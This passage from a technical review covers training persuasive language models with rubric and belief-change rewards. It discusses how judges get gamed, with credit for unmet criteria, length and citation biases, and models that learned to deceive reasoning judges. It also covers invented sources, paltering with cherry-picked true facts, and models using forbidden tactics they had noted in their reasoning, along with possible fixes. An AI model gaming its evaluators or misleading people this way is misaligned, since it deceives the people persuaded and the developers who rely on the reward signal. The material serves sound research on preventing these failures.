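Each c is 1 if the message meets a positive criterion and 0 if not, and w is that criterion's weight. Each f is 1 if the message has a particular fault, and v is the deduction for it. The divisor includes only the positive weights, so a message that meets every positive criterion and has no faults scores 1.

In GRPO, penalizing a fault and rewarding its absence are equivalent if the weights are the same. Rewarding the absence adds a constant to every answer's total and changes the divisor, and neither change affects the advantages. The two methods do differ if the developer raises all negative scores to zero, because all answers with negative scores then get the same reward.

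Message B, the invented message with twelve claims about the 30 km/h limit, shows how much the fact-check matters. Suppose its eight accurate claims meet the criteria for evidence and inference, and one of them answers the objection that journeys will take longer. The judge scores the message twice, once from the text alone and once after checking each claim.

| Criterion | Weight | Text alone | After fact-checking |
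|---|---|---|---|
| Gives specific evidence for its main reasons | 3 | Met | Met |
| Uses evidence from comparable streets | 2 | Met | Met |
| Gives reasons that together support the conclusion | 2 | Met | Met |
| Makes no false claims | 2 | Met | Not met |
| Answers the objection about journey times | 1 | Met | Met |
| Cites a source that does not exist | −4 | Not found | Found |
| Score | | 10 ÷ 10 = 1.0 | (8 − 4) ÷ 10 = 0.4 |

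Message A scores 0.9 either way because it doesn't address journey times, and message C scores 0.2. Without fact-checking, B ranks first, and GRPO gives B an advantage of +0.84 and A +0.56. Training would reinforce B, which cites an invented hospital study, more than A, which is honest. With fact-checking, the scores are the same as in the original example, and training reinforces only A.

The criterion "makes no false claims" is crude because once a message has failed it, further false claims don't lower the score. Deducting a fixed amount for each false claim solves this. Adding a claim then raises the expected score only if the credit it earns on other criteria exceeds the deduction multiplied by the chance that the claim is false. If the deduction is 2 points and the persuader is right 80% of the time, a claim has to earn more than 0.4 points on other criteria.

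Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. This gave the best results overall, and they describe fixed weights as easier to interpret but sometimes brittle. When training a persuader, a single rating has the additional risk that a persuasive style can affect the judge's rating even if the rubric never mentions style. Separate marks make such a preference easier to find.

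### Systems that use quality scores

Several systems for writing arguments use scores of this kind, but they often include persuasiveness among the criteria.

In *Dancing in Chains*, He, Lyu and Fung (2026) trained RebuttalAgent to answer reviewers' criticisms of scientific papers. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 70,000 examples written by stronger models, then used GRPO to reward it for following the format, reasoning well about the reviewer, writing a good response and avoiding stock phrases. The format check is automatic, and the model from the earlier stage supplies the other scores. That model rates the response on persuasiveness, clarity and correct use of evidence, so part of this reward is a prediction of belief change.

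He and colleagues removed criticisms that could only be answered with new experiments, because the model might have invented the results. This precaution is sensible for other persuaders too, since the Old Bailey results suggest that fabrication is most likely when the real evidence is thin. RebuttalAgent scored 18.3% higher on average than the original model on automated measures. He and colleagues trained a separate model, Rebuttal-RM, for evaluation, so that the judge used in training did not also grade the result.

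Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on scientific argumentation, including rebuttals. Their GRPO reward combines scores for a correct answer, logical consistency, use of the source text and correct format. They multiply the total by a factor that is lower for short reasoning and for reasoning that covers little of the source. The coverage part of this factor never falls below one half in their formula, so it discourages ungrounded reasoning without ruling it out. The source-use score measures how much of the reasoning can be traced to the source, so a model could quote a study at length, draw the wrong conclusion from it and still get a high source-use score.

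When Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona removed the reward for logical consistency, the 1-billion-parameter model's rebuttals were closer to human-written ones on all three similarity measures. They suspect that the model was exploiting weak measures. The consistency scores might also have been too noisy to help. Similarity to a human rebuttal cannot show which explanation is right, because a sound argument can differ from what a particular author wrote.

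Hu (2026), in *ARGUS*, uses scores only to revise drafts and doesn't change the model's parameters. ARGUS plans an argument for a particular audience, searches the web for evidence and writes a draft. A model then rates the draft for persuasiveness, coherence, factual accuracy, fit with the audience's values and rhetorical balance. If the total is too low, the system rewrites the weakest parts, and it keeps the best version.

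ARGUS raised the factual accuracy score by an average of 0.29 points on a scale from 0 to 5, and the persuasiveness score by 0.24, compared with writing the argument in one go. These averages cover three models and three sets of topics. GPT-5.4 gave both scores. If these scores are accurate, a system that looks up evidence while planning can improve both accuracy and persuasiveness. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the search from the effects of planning and revision.

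| System | Main qualities scored | Use of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | Criteria written for each medical or science question | Trains the model |
| RebuttalAgent (He and colleagues) | Reasoning, persuasiveness, clarity, use of evidence | Trains the model |
| Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona | Correct answer, consistency, use of the source | Trains the model |
| ARGUS (Hu) | Persuasiveness, coherence, accuracy, fit with the audience | Revises drafts |
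| STATe (Bamberger and colleagues) | Quality of partial and finished arguments | Chooses among drafts |

Like best-of-k selection, revising drafts limits the harm a flawed score can do, but the system has to repeat the work for every message.

### Misleading with true claims

Suppose a city tries the 30 km/h limit on 20 streets, and collisions fall on ten and rise on the other ten. A persuader arguing for the limit names five streets where collisions fell, gives the right figures and links to the city's data. Every claim passes the fact-check, and the evidence comes from comparable streets. But a reader who assumes the five are typical will be badly misled. Five streets picked at random from the 20 would all have had fewer collisions only 1.6% of the time, so that reader has good reason to think the limit works.

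The main objection to a quality reward that scores claims one at a time is that it allows paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. Costello and colleagues' truthful GPT-4o could still promote conspiracy theories. Training could make the problem worse, because if fact-checking lowers the reward for invented claims, choosing among true facts becomes the easiest way to make a weak case look strong.

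The reward could also score omissions. The standard account covers these under global sufficiency, which requires an argument to answer all objections. Wachsmuth and colleagues point out that the number of objections could be infinite, and mention a more practical standard that requires an argument to answer only the objections its author can anticipate.

A judge can detect an omission only if it has access to the evidence the persuader left out. One method is to list the most important evidence on both sides of each topic before training and turn it into criteria, such as "reports that collisions rose on ten of the 20 streets". The judge then applies the same criteria to every answer on a topic. Another method is to have the judge search for counter-evidence to each message. This can catch a misleading selection of evidence that nobody foresaw, but it requires a search for every answer,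 and two searches may produce different results.

Either method adds considerable work. Gunjal and colleagues could base their criteria on reference answers, but a developer training on policy questions would need someone to research each question. That person would also decide which counter-evidence matters, and supporters and opponents of a speed limit would probably list different evidence. The developer could ask both sides for lists and require the persuader to cover the few strongest points from the side it argues against. Requiring more than a few would make the messages long and the main point hard to find.

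Covering the other side may also make the persuader less persuasive, though not always. Wachsmuth and colleagues cite research on formal debates in which attacking the opponents' arguments tended to work better than relying on one's own. A persuader with a good answer to an objection may therefore gain by raising it. In the city with 20 streets, the persuader has no good answer, and a message that reports all the results gives little reason to support the limit.

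## How quality judges are gamed

A persuader can raise its quality score without arguing any better by finding messages that the judge overrates. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found two separate failures with models that answered medical and science questions. Judges credited criteria that the answers did not meet. The rubrics also left out qualities that matter, so a model could score well with worse answers even when the judge applied the rubric correctly. These models did not try to persuade anyone, so applying the results to persuaders is an inference.

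### Credit for unmet criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, a data company, used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on rubric scores. A weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, marked the criteria in some runs, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, marked them in others. Every 25 updates, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the model's answers against the same rubrics, but these marks did not affect training.

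To measure the first failure, the researchers looked only at new credits. These are criteria that the training judge marked as met at one checkpoint but not at the checkpoint before. The exploitation rate is the share of them that the panel rejects:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject ÷ weight of all new credits

If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. Criteria that split the panel don't count as errors, so the rate is probably too low.

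| Training judge | Subject | Wrong credits before training (share of all marks) | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with GPT-4o-mini, most new credits were for criteria that the whole panel judged the answers did not meet. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, behaved the same way. Their rate in medicine also began near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

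A noisy judge sometimes changes a correct verdict to a wrong one by chance, so the starting level is not evidence of gaming. Part of the rise could also have happened without gaming, because as a model runs out of real improvements, mistakes make up a larger share of new credits even if their number stays the same. But the scores also suggest gaming. In medicine, the panel's score for the answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 over the first 250 updates and then fell to 0.36, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising until almost the end of training.

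On a fixed set of answers, GPT-4o-mini had an F1 score of 76.3 against medical experts' marks, and GPT-OSS-120B had 80.2. Yet training against GPT-4o-mini produced about seven times as many wrong credits as training against GPT-OSS-120B, probably because training reinforces whichever answers the judge overrates. A developer should therefore also check the judge on answers from late in training.

The wrong credits fell into three groups of similar size. The examples here are invented and come from the argument about the 30 km/h limit.

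| The judge's error | Share of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion as the whole | 36.0% | The criterion requires collision figures and their source. The message gives only the figures. |
| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The criterion requires an answer to the objection about journey times. The message says that residents will soon adjust, and the judge supplies the rest of the answer itself. |
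| Matching the topic and not the exact claim | 29.4% | The criterion requires evidence from residential streets. The message cites a study of motorways. |

The second error is especially serious for a judge of arguments. If a persuader leaves out the step from its evidence to its conclusion and the judge fills it in, the persuader gets credit for the judge's reasoning.

The three shares were nearly the same for both judges and changed little during training. Models described and sorted the 53,447 cases, so the sorting may have produced some of this similarity. If the similarity is real, a better judge makes fewer errors, but of the same kinds, and a developer can look for these three errors with any judge.

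*MetaRubric* tests this more directly. It calls the error "vacuous credit" when the required content is missing entirely. GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 answers from training, deleting everything that satisfied a particular criterion but keeping the general remarks around it. GPT-4o-mini still gave 82.0% of the credits it had given before, and GPT-5.4-mini gave 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted general remarks and kept the required content, the judges gave 93.1% and 95.0% of their earlier credits, respectively. So both judges sometimes noticed that the required content was missing, but usually they did not. The edits may have left traces of that content, in which case the judges were slightly more accurate than these figures suggest.

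Mistaken credits harm training because GRPO compares messages within a group. If one message answers the objection about journey times and another only mentions that some people object, crediting both gives GRPO no basis for favoring the first. *MetaRubric* also found that removing a single mistaken credit could change an answer's advantage from positive to negative.

### What the rubric leaves out

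With the stronger judge, Mahmoud and colleagues could study the second failure mostly on its own. They compared the trained medical model's answers with the original model's. The panel of three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but the same panel preferred the original model on 78.4% when it did not see the rubric.

The judges without the rubric still had instructions to count false claims and to rate a long answer with several errors below a short, fully accurate one. This standard is sensible, but it probably pushed the judges towards the original model's shorter answers, so 78.4% may overstate how often other readers would prefer them.

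*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar reversal in medicine with different models. Two judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model in 65.7% and 93.6% of comparisons. But in science, one judge almost always preferred the trained model and the other almost always preferred the untrained one, while in writing both preferred the trained model. An argument is writing that depends on facts, so it is hard to say which of these results would apply to a model trained to persuade.

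Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is what their rubrics reward. They sorted 12,956 criteria into two types: presence criteria, which require the answer to contain something, such as three symptoms of a disease or advice to see a doctor, and absence criteria, which require it not to contain something, such as false statements. Presence criteria had 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria had 8.6%. Rubric writers can list what a good answer should contain, but they cannot easily list every way in which an answer could mislead.

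During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A model can add the same disclaimer to almost any medical answer, so this is probably one of the easiest ways to raise its score.

The answers also grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. On seven-point scales, the judges without the rubric rated the trained model's answers 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 2.91 lower for conciseness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 0.85 lower for factual correctness.

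### The likeness to persuasion training

As training went on, the medical answers contained more factual claims and more incorrect ones. Meeting more presence criteria was correlated with making more claims (r = 0.44) and more incorrect claims (r = 0.20), but had almost no correlation with the error rate (r = −0.01). Persuaders in the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues also produced claim-dense text, but the share of their claims that were accurate fell.

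The lower rating for factual correctness is on a scale based on the number of false claims, not their proportion. An answer with one or two minor errors gets 5 out of 7, and one with five or more gets 1. If an answer becomes three times as long with the same error rate, its rating falls. The medical results are therefore good evidence that a rubric can lead to more false claims, but weak evidence that it makes each claim less reliable.

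A plausible common cause of the extra errors is that both rewards can rise when a model adds claims, and fall little or not at all when those claims are false. A belief-change reward rises when the claims persuade the receiver, and a rubric that mostly checks whether listed items are present gives points when the claims match an item. This is an inference, since the correlations reported by Mahmoud and colleagues do not establish what caused the extra errors even in medicine.

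### Adding up the points

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the gaming to scoring by weighted sum. When a judge adds up marks for separate criteria, a model can make up for missing the most important criterion by meeting several easy ones. In one example, the trained model took more than 2,000 characters to tell the user to call the emergency services.

The researchers kept the medical criteria word for word and changed only how they converted the judge's marks into a reward. They then scored the trained models on the full medical rubrics and on separate criteria for whether an answer gets the main decision right. Doctors wrote these separate criteria, which were not used in training.

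| Reward | Score on the full rubrics | Score on the doctors' separate criteria |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, answers 42% shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Groups of criteria, with credit only if the whole group is met | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the loss, and giving the whole list a single score recovered slightly more. Gunjal and colleagues also found that a single score worked well. Shortening the answers recovered almost nothing, so length was probably a symptom rather than a cause of the loss.

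None of these changes brought the result close to the untrained model's 54.1. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the loss to what the rubric omits, which could explain the remainder, so the two accounts are compatible. For instance, one of the doctors' criteria required the answer not to bury a referral in verbose text, and a training rubric that doesn't mention this doesn't reward a model for being brief.

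A developer training a persuader could group together the criteria that a single piece of evidence must meet: the source exists, the figure is correct, the streets are comparable and the conclusion follows. A message with an invented source would then get no credit for quoting a precise figure from it. But when the researchers merged every criterion into a single group, all the responses in about two-thirds of GRPO groups received the same reward, and the model learned nothing from them.

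### Length, authority and tone

Judges also have preferences outside the scoring criteria, and GRPO can magnify them. Suppose four messages deserve the same score of 0.80, but the judge gives two of them 0.82 because they are longer. GRPO divides each score's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, so the longer messages get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. When messages are otherwise equal, a preference too small to matter in a single judgement can therefore determine what the persuader learns.

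Studies have repeatedly found that judges prefer longer responses. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue systems, model judges favoured longer responses by 17.3% and human judges by 12.9%. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that judges from the Gemma and Qwen families also strongly preferred longer answers.

Apparent authority also affects judges' verdicts. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) attached labels to answers and found that judges ranked answers attributed to an expert highest, followed by those attributed to an ordinary person, a language model and an unknown author. The judges also preferred answers dated 2025 to answers dated 1950, but rarely mentioned the date in their explanations. *The Silent Judge* (2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash and found the same order for people, models and unknown authors, and none of the explanations mentioned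 the labels. A developer who reads only a judge's explanations would miss this bias, but could detect it by swapping the labels and scoring the same text again.

Citations are the form of authority that matters most for arguments. The study of preference data found that four of its six model judges preferred answers with more diverse citations, which raised the win rate by 5.2 to 7.5 percentage points. People had a weaker preference for them. The preference may be reasonable, since varied sources often indicate careful work, but the judges could not open the sources. According to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), earlier experiments found that fake references influence both model and human judges.

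There is less evidence about confident tone. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) describes a tone bias, in which judges confuse polite or emotional wording with quality, but an argument can be confident without being polite. The closest evidence on confidence comes from an experiment with praise.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave judges a known bias. The judge added a bonus if an answer contained self-praise, blessings or certain words, or followed a certain format. In six of eight combinations of bias and task, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learned to collect the bonus while its score without the bonus fell or stopped rising. On medical questions, the model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1, compared with 42.8 before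 training and 47.4 after training without a bonus. The bonus was large, at 0.5 on a scale where the researchers counted any answer above 0.5 as a success, so a model would probably take longer to exploit most natural biases.

Wang and colleagues also found that the more strongly a favoured feature was already associated with good answers, the sooner the model began to exploit the bias. This order held exactly in both tasks, although there were only six cases in total. If the pattern holds for arguments, a persuader would quickly learn to exploit a judge's bias toward citations, because good arguments often have them.

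### Human judges

Models can mislead human judges in the same way. Wen and colleagues (2024) found that training on human approval made models' wrong answers more convincing to the people who evaluated them, although nobody had trained the models to deceive. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) treats this result as the closest precedent for its own work on invented citations. Wen and colleagues also reported that a detector trained to recognise intentional deception from a model's internal activity did not work on this unintentional kind. Developers therefore cannot assume that a lie detector will catch deception that a persuasive model learns unintentionally.

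Later work has mostly identified particular preferences that could produce such an effect. People favoured longer responses in *MTalk-Bench* and more diverse citations in the study of preference data. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reviews evidence that human raters favour answers that match a user's beliefs. It also notes that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. None of these studies repeated Wen and colleagues' experiment with current models, so the size of the effect today is unclear.

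A rater who already supports the speed limit may overrate arguments for it, just as raters overrate answers that agree with a user. The developer could recruit raters from both sides and compare their scores. More raters would not help with fabricated sources, though, unless they have time to look them up. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* argues that raters can't tell a sourced answer from one that only looks sourced unless they check, and checking is the step that takes the most work.

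### Stronger judges

A stronger judge mainly reduces the first failure, but Mahmoud and colleagues found that it also reduced the loss of quality. When GPT-5.4 rated the answers without a rubric, the medical model scored 2.26 points lower overall than the original after training with the weak judge and 0.95 points lower after training with the strong one. In science, the drop shrank from 1.65 to 0.31. Both models still got worse with the strong judge, because a stronger judge applies an incomplete rubric more faithfully but doesn't add the missing criteria.

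A strong judge can also be fooled. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate GPT-OSS-120B, then trained other models against them. When the small judges scored answers directly, they gave rising scores while GPT-OSS-120B gave falling ones, a familiar pattern. When the small judges reasoned before scoring, GPT-OSS-120B's scores rose too, but the researchers read the answers and found that the models had learned to deceive the judges. The same deception worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in training. In a creative writing test that GPT-4.1 judged, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model won about 90% of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

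The judges' instructions already included a rule against such answers. This result also gives less reason to trust a panel, because several judges can share a weakness. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that this is true of their own panel. Its marks agreed with those of medical and science experts about as well as experts usually agree with one another, but that comparison used answers from older models that had not been trained against a rubric.

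Another approach is to reduce the number of criteria the judge has to assess. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) separates criteria that a program can check against known facts from those that require a judge. For an argument, a program could check that a link opens and that a quoted figure appears on the linked page, but a judge would still have to decide whether the figure supports the conclusion.

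### Negative criteria

The obvious remedy for a rubric full of presence criteria is to add criteria that penalize faults. This addresses the second failure, but only for faults that someone thought to write down. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest it as a next step but did not test it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) notes that negative criteria take extra effort to write, and instead leaves out criteria at random during training, which limits how often any one of them can influence the model. This could reduce the harm from a single flawed criterion, but it does not add criteria that the rubric lacks.

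If a fault only lowers the score, a persuader can make up the lost points elsewhere. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attaches a failure clause to each group of criteria, and an answer that triggers the clause loses all credit for that group. Before any training, the researchers tested this by adding a needless, risky medical test to the answers. The reward rose by 0.3 points under the weighted sum but fell by 5.8 under their method. In training, the score on the doctors' separate criteria rose from 34.5 to 36.8 with the clauses, but a gain that small could come from variation between runs.

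*V-Rubrics* (2026), which concerns questions about images, goes further and lets one confirmed fault cancel all positive credit. This would stop a persuader from inventing sources, but it relies heavily on the fact-checker's accuracy. Suppose the checker wrongly rejects 5% of accurate claims, independently of one another. A message with three accurate claims would lose all credit about 14% of the time, and one with twelve about 46% of the time, so the persuader would learn to make very few claims. A veto is therefore safer for faults that a checker rarely gets wrong, such as a nonexistent source, than for every doubtful claim.

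### A cap for unsupported claims

*MetaRubric* limits credit in two places. For each criterion, the judge gives three scores: whether the answer satisfies the criterion, whether it contains the required content, and whether the evidence supports it. The credit is the lowest of the three. This should reduce credit for missing content, since a generous first score cannot make up for a low second one. The judge then rates how well the evidence supports the answer's claims as a whole, including those that no criterion mentions, and the rubric score cannot exceed that rating:

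reward = lower of (rubric score, support for all claims) × (1 + quality) ÷ 2

*MetaRubric* scores quality as the lowest of three ratings, for relevance, coherence and concision, so an irrelevant or padded answer can lose up to half its reward. It combines this score with a second reward for how many facts a small model can recover from the answer.

Message B, with twelve claims of which four are false, scored 1.0 when the judge read only the text. If the judge capped the score at the share of supported claims, B could score at most 0.67 and would rank below message A, at 0.9. A persuader could raise B's cap to 0.83 by adding twelve true but trivial claims. The concision rating discourages such padding, as long as the judge detects it.

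Without the evidence checks, scores fell by 1.22 points on a medical test and 2.59 on a dental one. The researchers removed the cap and the checks on individual criteria together, so the effect of the cap alone is unknown. They also trained each version only once. On one of the medical tasks, the judge could check claims against the study's abstract, but for an argument, the developer would have to supply the evidence.

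### Attacking the rubric before training

A developer can also look for a rubric's gaps before a persuader finds them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this by having one model write bad answers that earn full marks. The paper's simplest example is an answer that names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, which earns full marks if the rubric checks only the capital's name. A second model confirms that the fault is real and serious, and a third revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model finds the other criteria intact. The cycle repeats up to seven times.

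The researchers measured a rubric's quality by how often it gave the better of two answers the higher score. The revised rubrics did so 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the originals and 74.0% for the best competing method. The number of criteria hardly changed, so most of the improvement came from better criteria rather than longer lists. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacking model described possible faults without writing out the bad answers.

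Models trained on these rubrics also outperformed those trained on competing rubrics in 13 of 15 comparisons, and the advantage remained when the tests adjusted for length and style. Yang and colleagues call this indirect evidence that the method reduces reward hacking. They did not measure whether the models learned to exploit the rubrics less during training.

This method seems well suited to arguments, because the attacker could write a message that cites only the five streets where collisions fell. The repaired rubric would include a question about the other streets. But the model that confirms faults would need access to the evidence, as any quality judge does. During training, a persuader may also find faults that the attacker never tried, so the developer could repeat the attack using the persuader's later messages.

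### Stopping early

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to notice when training has stopped helping, without paying for a panel. They show the model the rubric and let it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then calculate how probable the model finds those answers with the rubric in view and without it. The difference is the self-internalization gap:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

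If the averages are −1.5 and −1.2, the gap is −0.3. The gap moves towards zero as the answers the model writes without seeing the rubric become more like those it would write with the rubric.

In all four main runs, the gap closely tracked the panel's score (r between 0.91 and 0.97) and was nearest to zero within 100 updates of the panel's highest score. With the weak judge, this happened midway through training, while the judge's own score was still rising, so the gap revealed a problem that was not visible in the reward.

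Stopping then would have prevented a modest loss of quality. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 after 200 updates, then fell to 0.277 after 450. The model trained with the strong judge finished at 0.316, so replacing the judge helped more than stopping on time would have.

In the same experiment, the panel gave the untrained medical model's answers a score of 0.75 when the model could see the rubric. That is about twice the highest score that training with the weak judge achieved without the rubric. For a topic that already has a rubric, the developer could more simply put the criteria in the persuader's instructions and skip the training. This would not work for new topics, and the persuader would still lack any criterion that the rubric left out.

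Stopping training early cannot fix an incomplete rubric either. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept improving until the last checkpoint, even though judges without the rubric mostly preferred the original model's answers. A developer who relied on the gap would have kept training, so some checks during training need judges that have not seen the rubric.

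## Combining the two rewards and testing the result

A developer who wants a persuader to be both honest and convincing can combine the two rewards, since a persuader can earn the belief-change reward dishonestly or the quality reward without convincing the receiver. The developer then has to decide how much of one reward the persuader may give up to gain more of the other.

### Four designs

In these formulas, B is belief change as a fraction of the scale, so a rise of 6 points on a 100-point scale is 0.06. Q is the quality score, from 0 to 1.

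| Design | Formula | What the persuader can trade away |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | B + w × Q | Any amount of quality, if belief rises enough |
| Penalty | B − λ × number of bad tactics | One listed tactic for every λ of extra belief, and unlisted tactics for nothing |
| Gate | B if Q is at least t, otherwise a fixed low score | All quality above t |
| Constraint | Highest average B with average Q at or above q | Quality in some conversations, if others make up the average |

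A weighted sum, B + wQ, lets a large enough gain in belief change outweigh a loss of quality. The three invented messages about the 30 km/h limit were an honest one (B = 0.06, Q = 0.9), one with four false claims (B = 0.12, Q = 0.4) and a veiled threat (B = 0.15, Q = 0.2). With w at 0.1, they score 0.15, 0.16 and 0.17, so the threat scores highest. With w at 0.2, they score 0.24, 0.20 and 0.19, so the honest message does. But a weight that works for these messages can fail elsewhere. At 0.2, a fabrication that reduced a message's quality from 1 to 0 would still increase its total reward if it raised belief by more than 20 points, as an invented confession easily might. The weight can also have a large effect on how well training works. Liu and colleagues found that doubling one weight in PROBE-RPO more than halved acceptance.

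GRPO uses only the differences in reward within a group, so when the two rewards have equal weights, the one whose scores are further apart has more influence. With w at 1, the three messages get advantages of +1.36, −0.35 and −1.01. These are almost the same as under the quality reward alone, because the quality scores are much further apart than the belief changes.

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) offer a remedy for problems of scale when training with several rewards at once. They point out that GRPO can also erase differences between answers. Suppose a group has two answers and there are two yes-or-no rewards. If one answer earns neither reward, the other gets the same advantage whether it earns one or both. Their method normalises each reward separately within the group, adds up the results and rescales them over the whole batch. It outperformed ordinary GRPO on tool use,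 mathematics and programming.

Normalising the two rewards separately gives the three messages sums of +0.02, −0.07 and +0.05 before the final rescaling. The rewards almost cancel out, and the threat scores slightly higher than the other two messages. Doubling the weight on quality changes the sums to +1.38, −0.41 and −0.97. So the method puts the rewards on the same scale, but the developer still has to decide how much weight to give each one.

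A penalty replaces the quality score with a list of faults. This makes it easier to see why a message lost reward, but the list has to be complete. The penalty Wei and colleagues used, for example, does not cover leaving out evidence.

When one reward is much easier to raise than the other, Liu, Dong and colleagues recommend a gate, which gives credit for the easy reward only after the model meets a threshold on the hard one. They found that without a gate the model often keeps raising the easy reward whatever the weights, and that a gate worked better than increasing the hard reward's weight. Their evidence comes from mathematics, with correct answers and a length limit as the two rewards. For a persuader, belief change is probably the easier reward, at least against a receiver that cannot check facts. With a quality threshold of 0.6, only the honest message about the speed limit would earn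 credit for belief change.

The developer also has to choose a score for messages that fail the gate. If it is zero, a failed message scores higher than an honest one that happens to lower the receiver's belief, so the score for failing should be below the lowest score a passing message can get. If every message in a group fails, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from them. Adding the quality score to every message's total lets the model learn from differences in quality among failing messages. It also discourages a persuader from drifting from a quality score of 0.9 down to 0.6.

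A gate depends heavily on the judge because one mistaken credit can raise a message above the threshold. The weak judge's new credits were often wrong in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, so a developer should use the best available judge for the gate.

Wei and colleagues define their goal as the largest belief change that keeps an alignment score at or above a set level. A trainer can approximate this with a weighted sum of the two rewards, raising the weight on quality when average quality is too low and lowering it when quality is higher than necessary. The developer then chooses the required level of quality instead of choosing the weight directly.

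A persuader can satisfy a constraint on the average score even if some of its conversations score badly. If 90% of conversations score 0.95 and the rest score 0.10, the average is 0.865, which satisfies a minimum of 0.85. The persuader could fabricate only in cases with little real evidence, where fabrication raises belief most. The developer could set a separate minimum for those cases, or for the worst tenth of conversations.

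### The remedies of Wei and colleagues

Wei and colleagues tested several remedies in the Old Bailey game, all against the stubborn juror. The simplest was guidance, which gave the prosecutor definitions of all 42 tactics, marked as allowed or forbidden, and told it not to invent evidence. Before any reinforcement learning, guidance reduced the number of misaligned tactics per game by 6.2% for the 4-billion-parameter model and 13.8% for the 8-billion-parameter model.

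The researchers also trained some models to imitate clean demonstrations. A teacher model played the prosecutor in 200 cases, and the researchers kept 614 games in which the auditor found no misaligned tactics. Misaligned tactics fell by 19.2% and 27.2% when each model imitated its own clean games, and by 45.1% and 16.4% when GPT-5.4-mini was the teacher.

Within 100 updates of training on belief change alone, the models had largely gone back to misaligned tactics, although those that had imitated GPT-5.4-mini still used fewer than those that had not. In some games, the model noted in its written reasoning which tactics were forbidden and then used them in its argument. Guidance and demonstrations change how the model argues at the start of training, but a reward for belief change still reinforces any forbidden tactic that produces it.

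Wei and colleagues then subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each misaligned tactic that appeared in a game and trained for 200 updates, with the guidance still in the prompt.

| Starting point | Model | Misaligned tactics per game | Belief change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance only | 4 billion parameters | −56.7% | +27.3% |
| Guidance only | 8 billion parameters | −55.3% | +26.0% |
| Guidance and GPT-5.4-mini demonstrations | 4 billion parameters | −72.1% | +31.0% |
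| Guidance and GPT-5.4-mini demonstrations | 8 billion parameters | −60.5% | +48.5% |

So the models became more persuasive while using far fewer misaligned tactics. But their persuasiveness rose much less than it had with training on belief change alone, which raised it by 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger one in half as many updates. Demonstrations from GPT-5.4-mini narrowed this gap, probably because they gave the persuader effective honest arguments to build on. Models that imitated their own clean games ended up about where they would have been without demonstrations.

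The model that assigned the penalties also audited the results, so some of the improvement could come from wording that this auditor misses. The human check of the auditor is somewhat reassuring because it included games from penalised models after 100 updates, though not after 200. Tests with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the juror gave similar results, but they test the choice of receiver more than the choice of auditor.

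The last remedy was to train the persuader to recognise fabricated evidence. Real evidence items averaged about 33 words and the extracted fabrications only about 10, so a model could have passed a simple test by checking length. The researchers therefore added real items with one detail changed, which the model had to reject, and paraphrases of real items, which it had to accept. Detection became almost perfect, but the number of misaligned tactics hardly changed.

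This result probably rules out a large benefit, but the count of tactics would not show a drop from six fabrications to two. Detection training might also work better with a penalty, because the reward would then favour leaving out fabrications the model can recognise.

### What a penalty of 0.3 deters

Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the penalised reward is:

reward = final belief − initial belief − 0.3 × number of different misaligned tactics used

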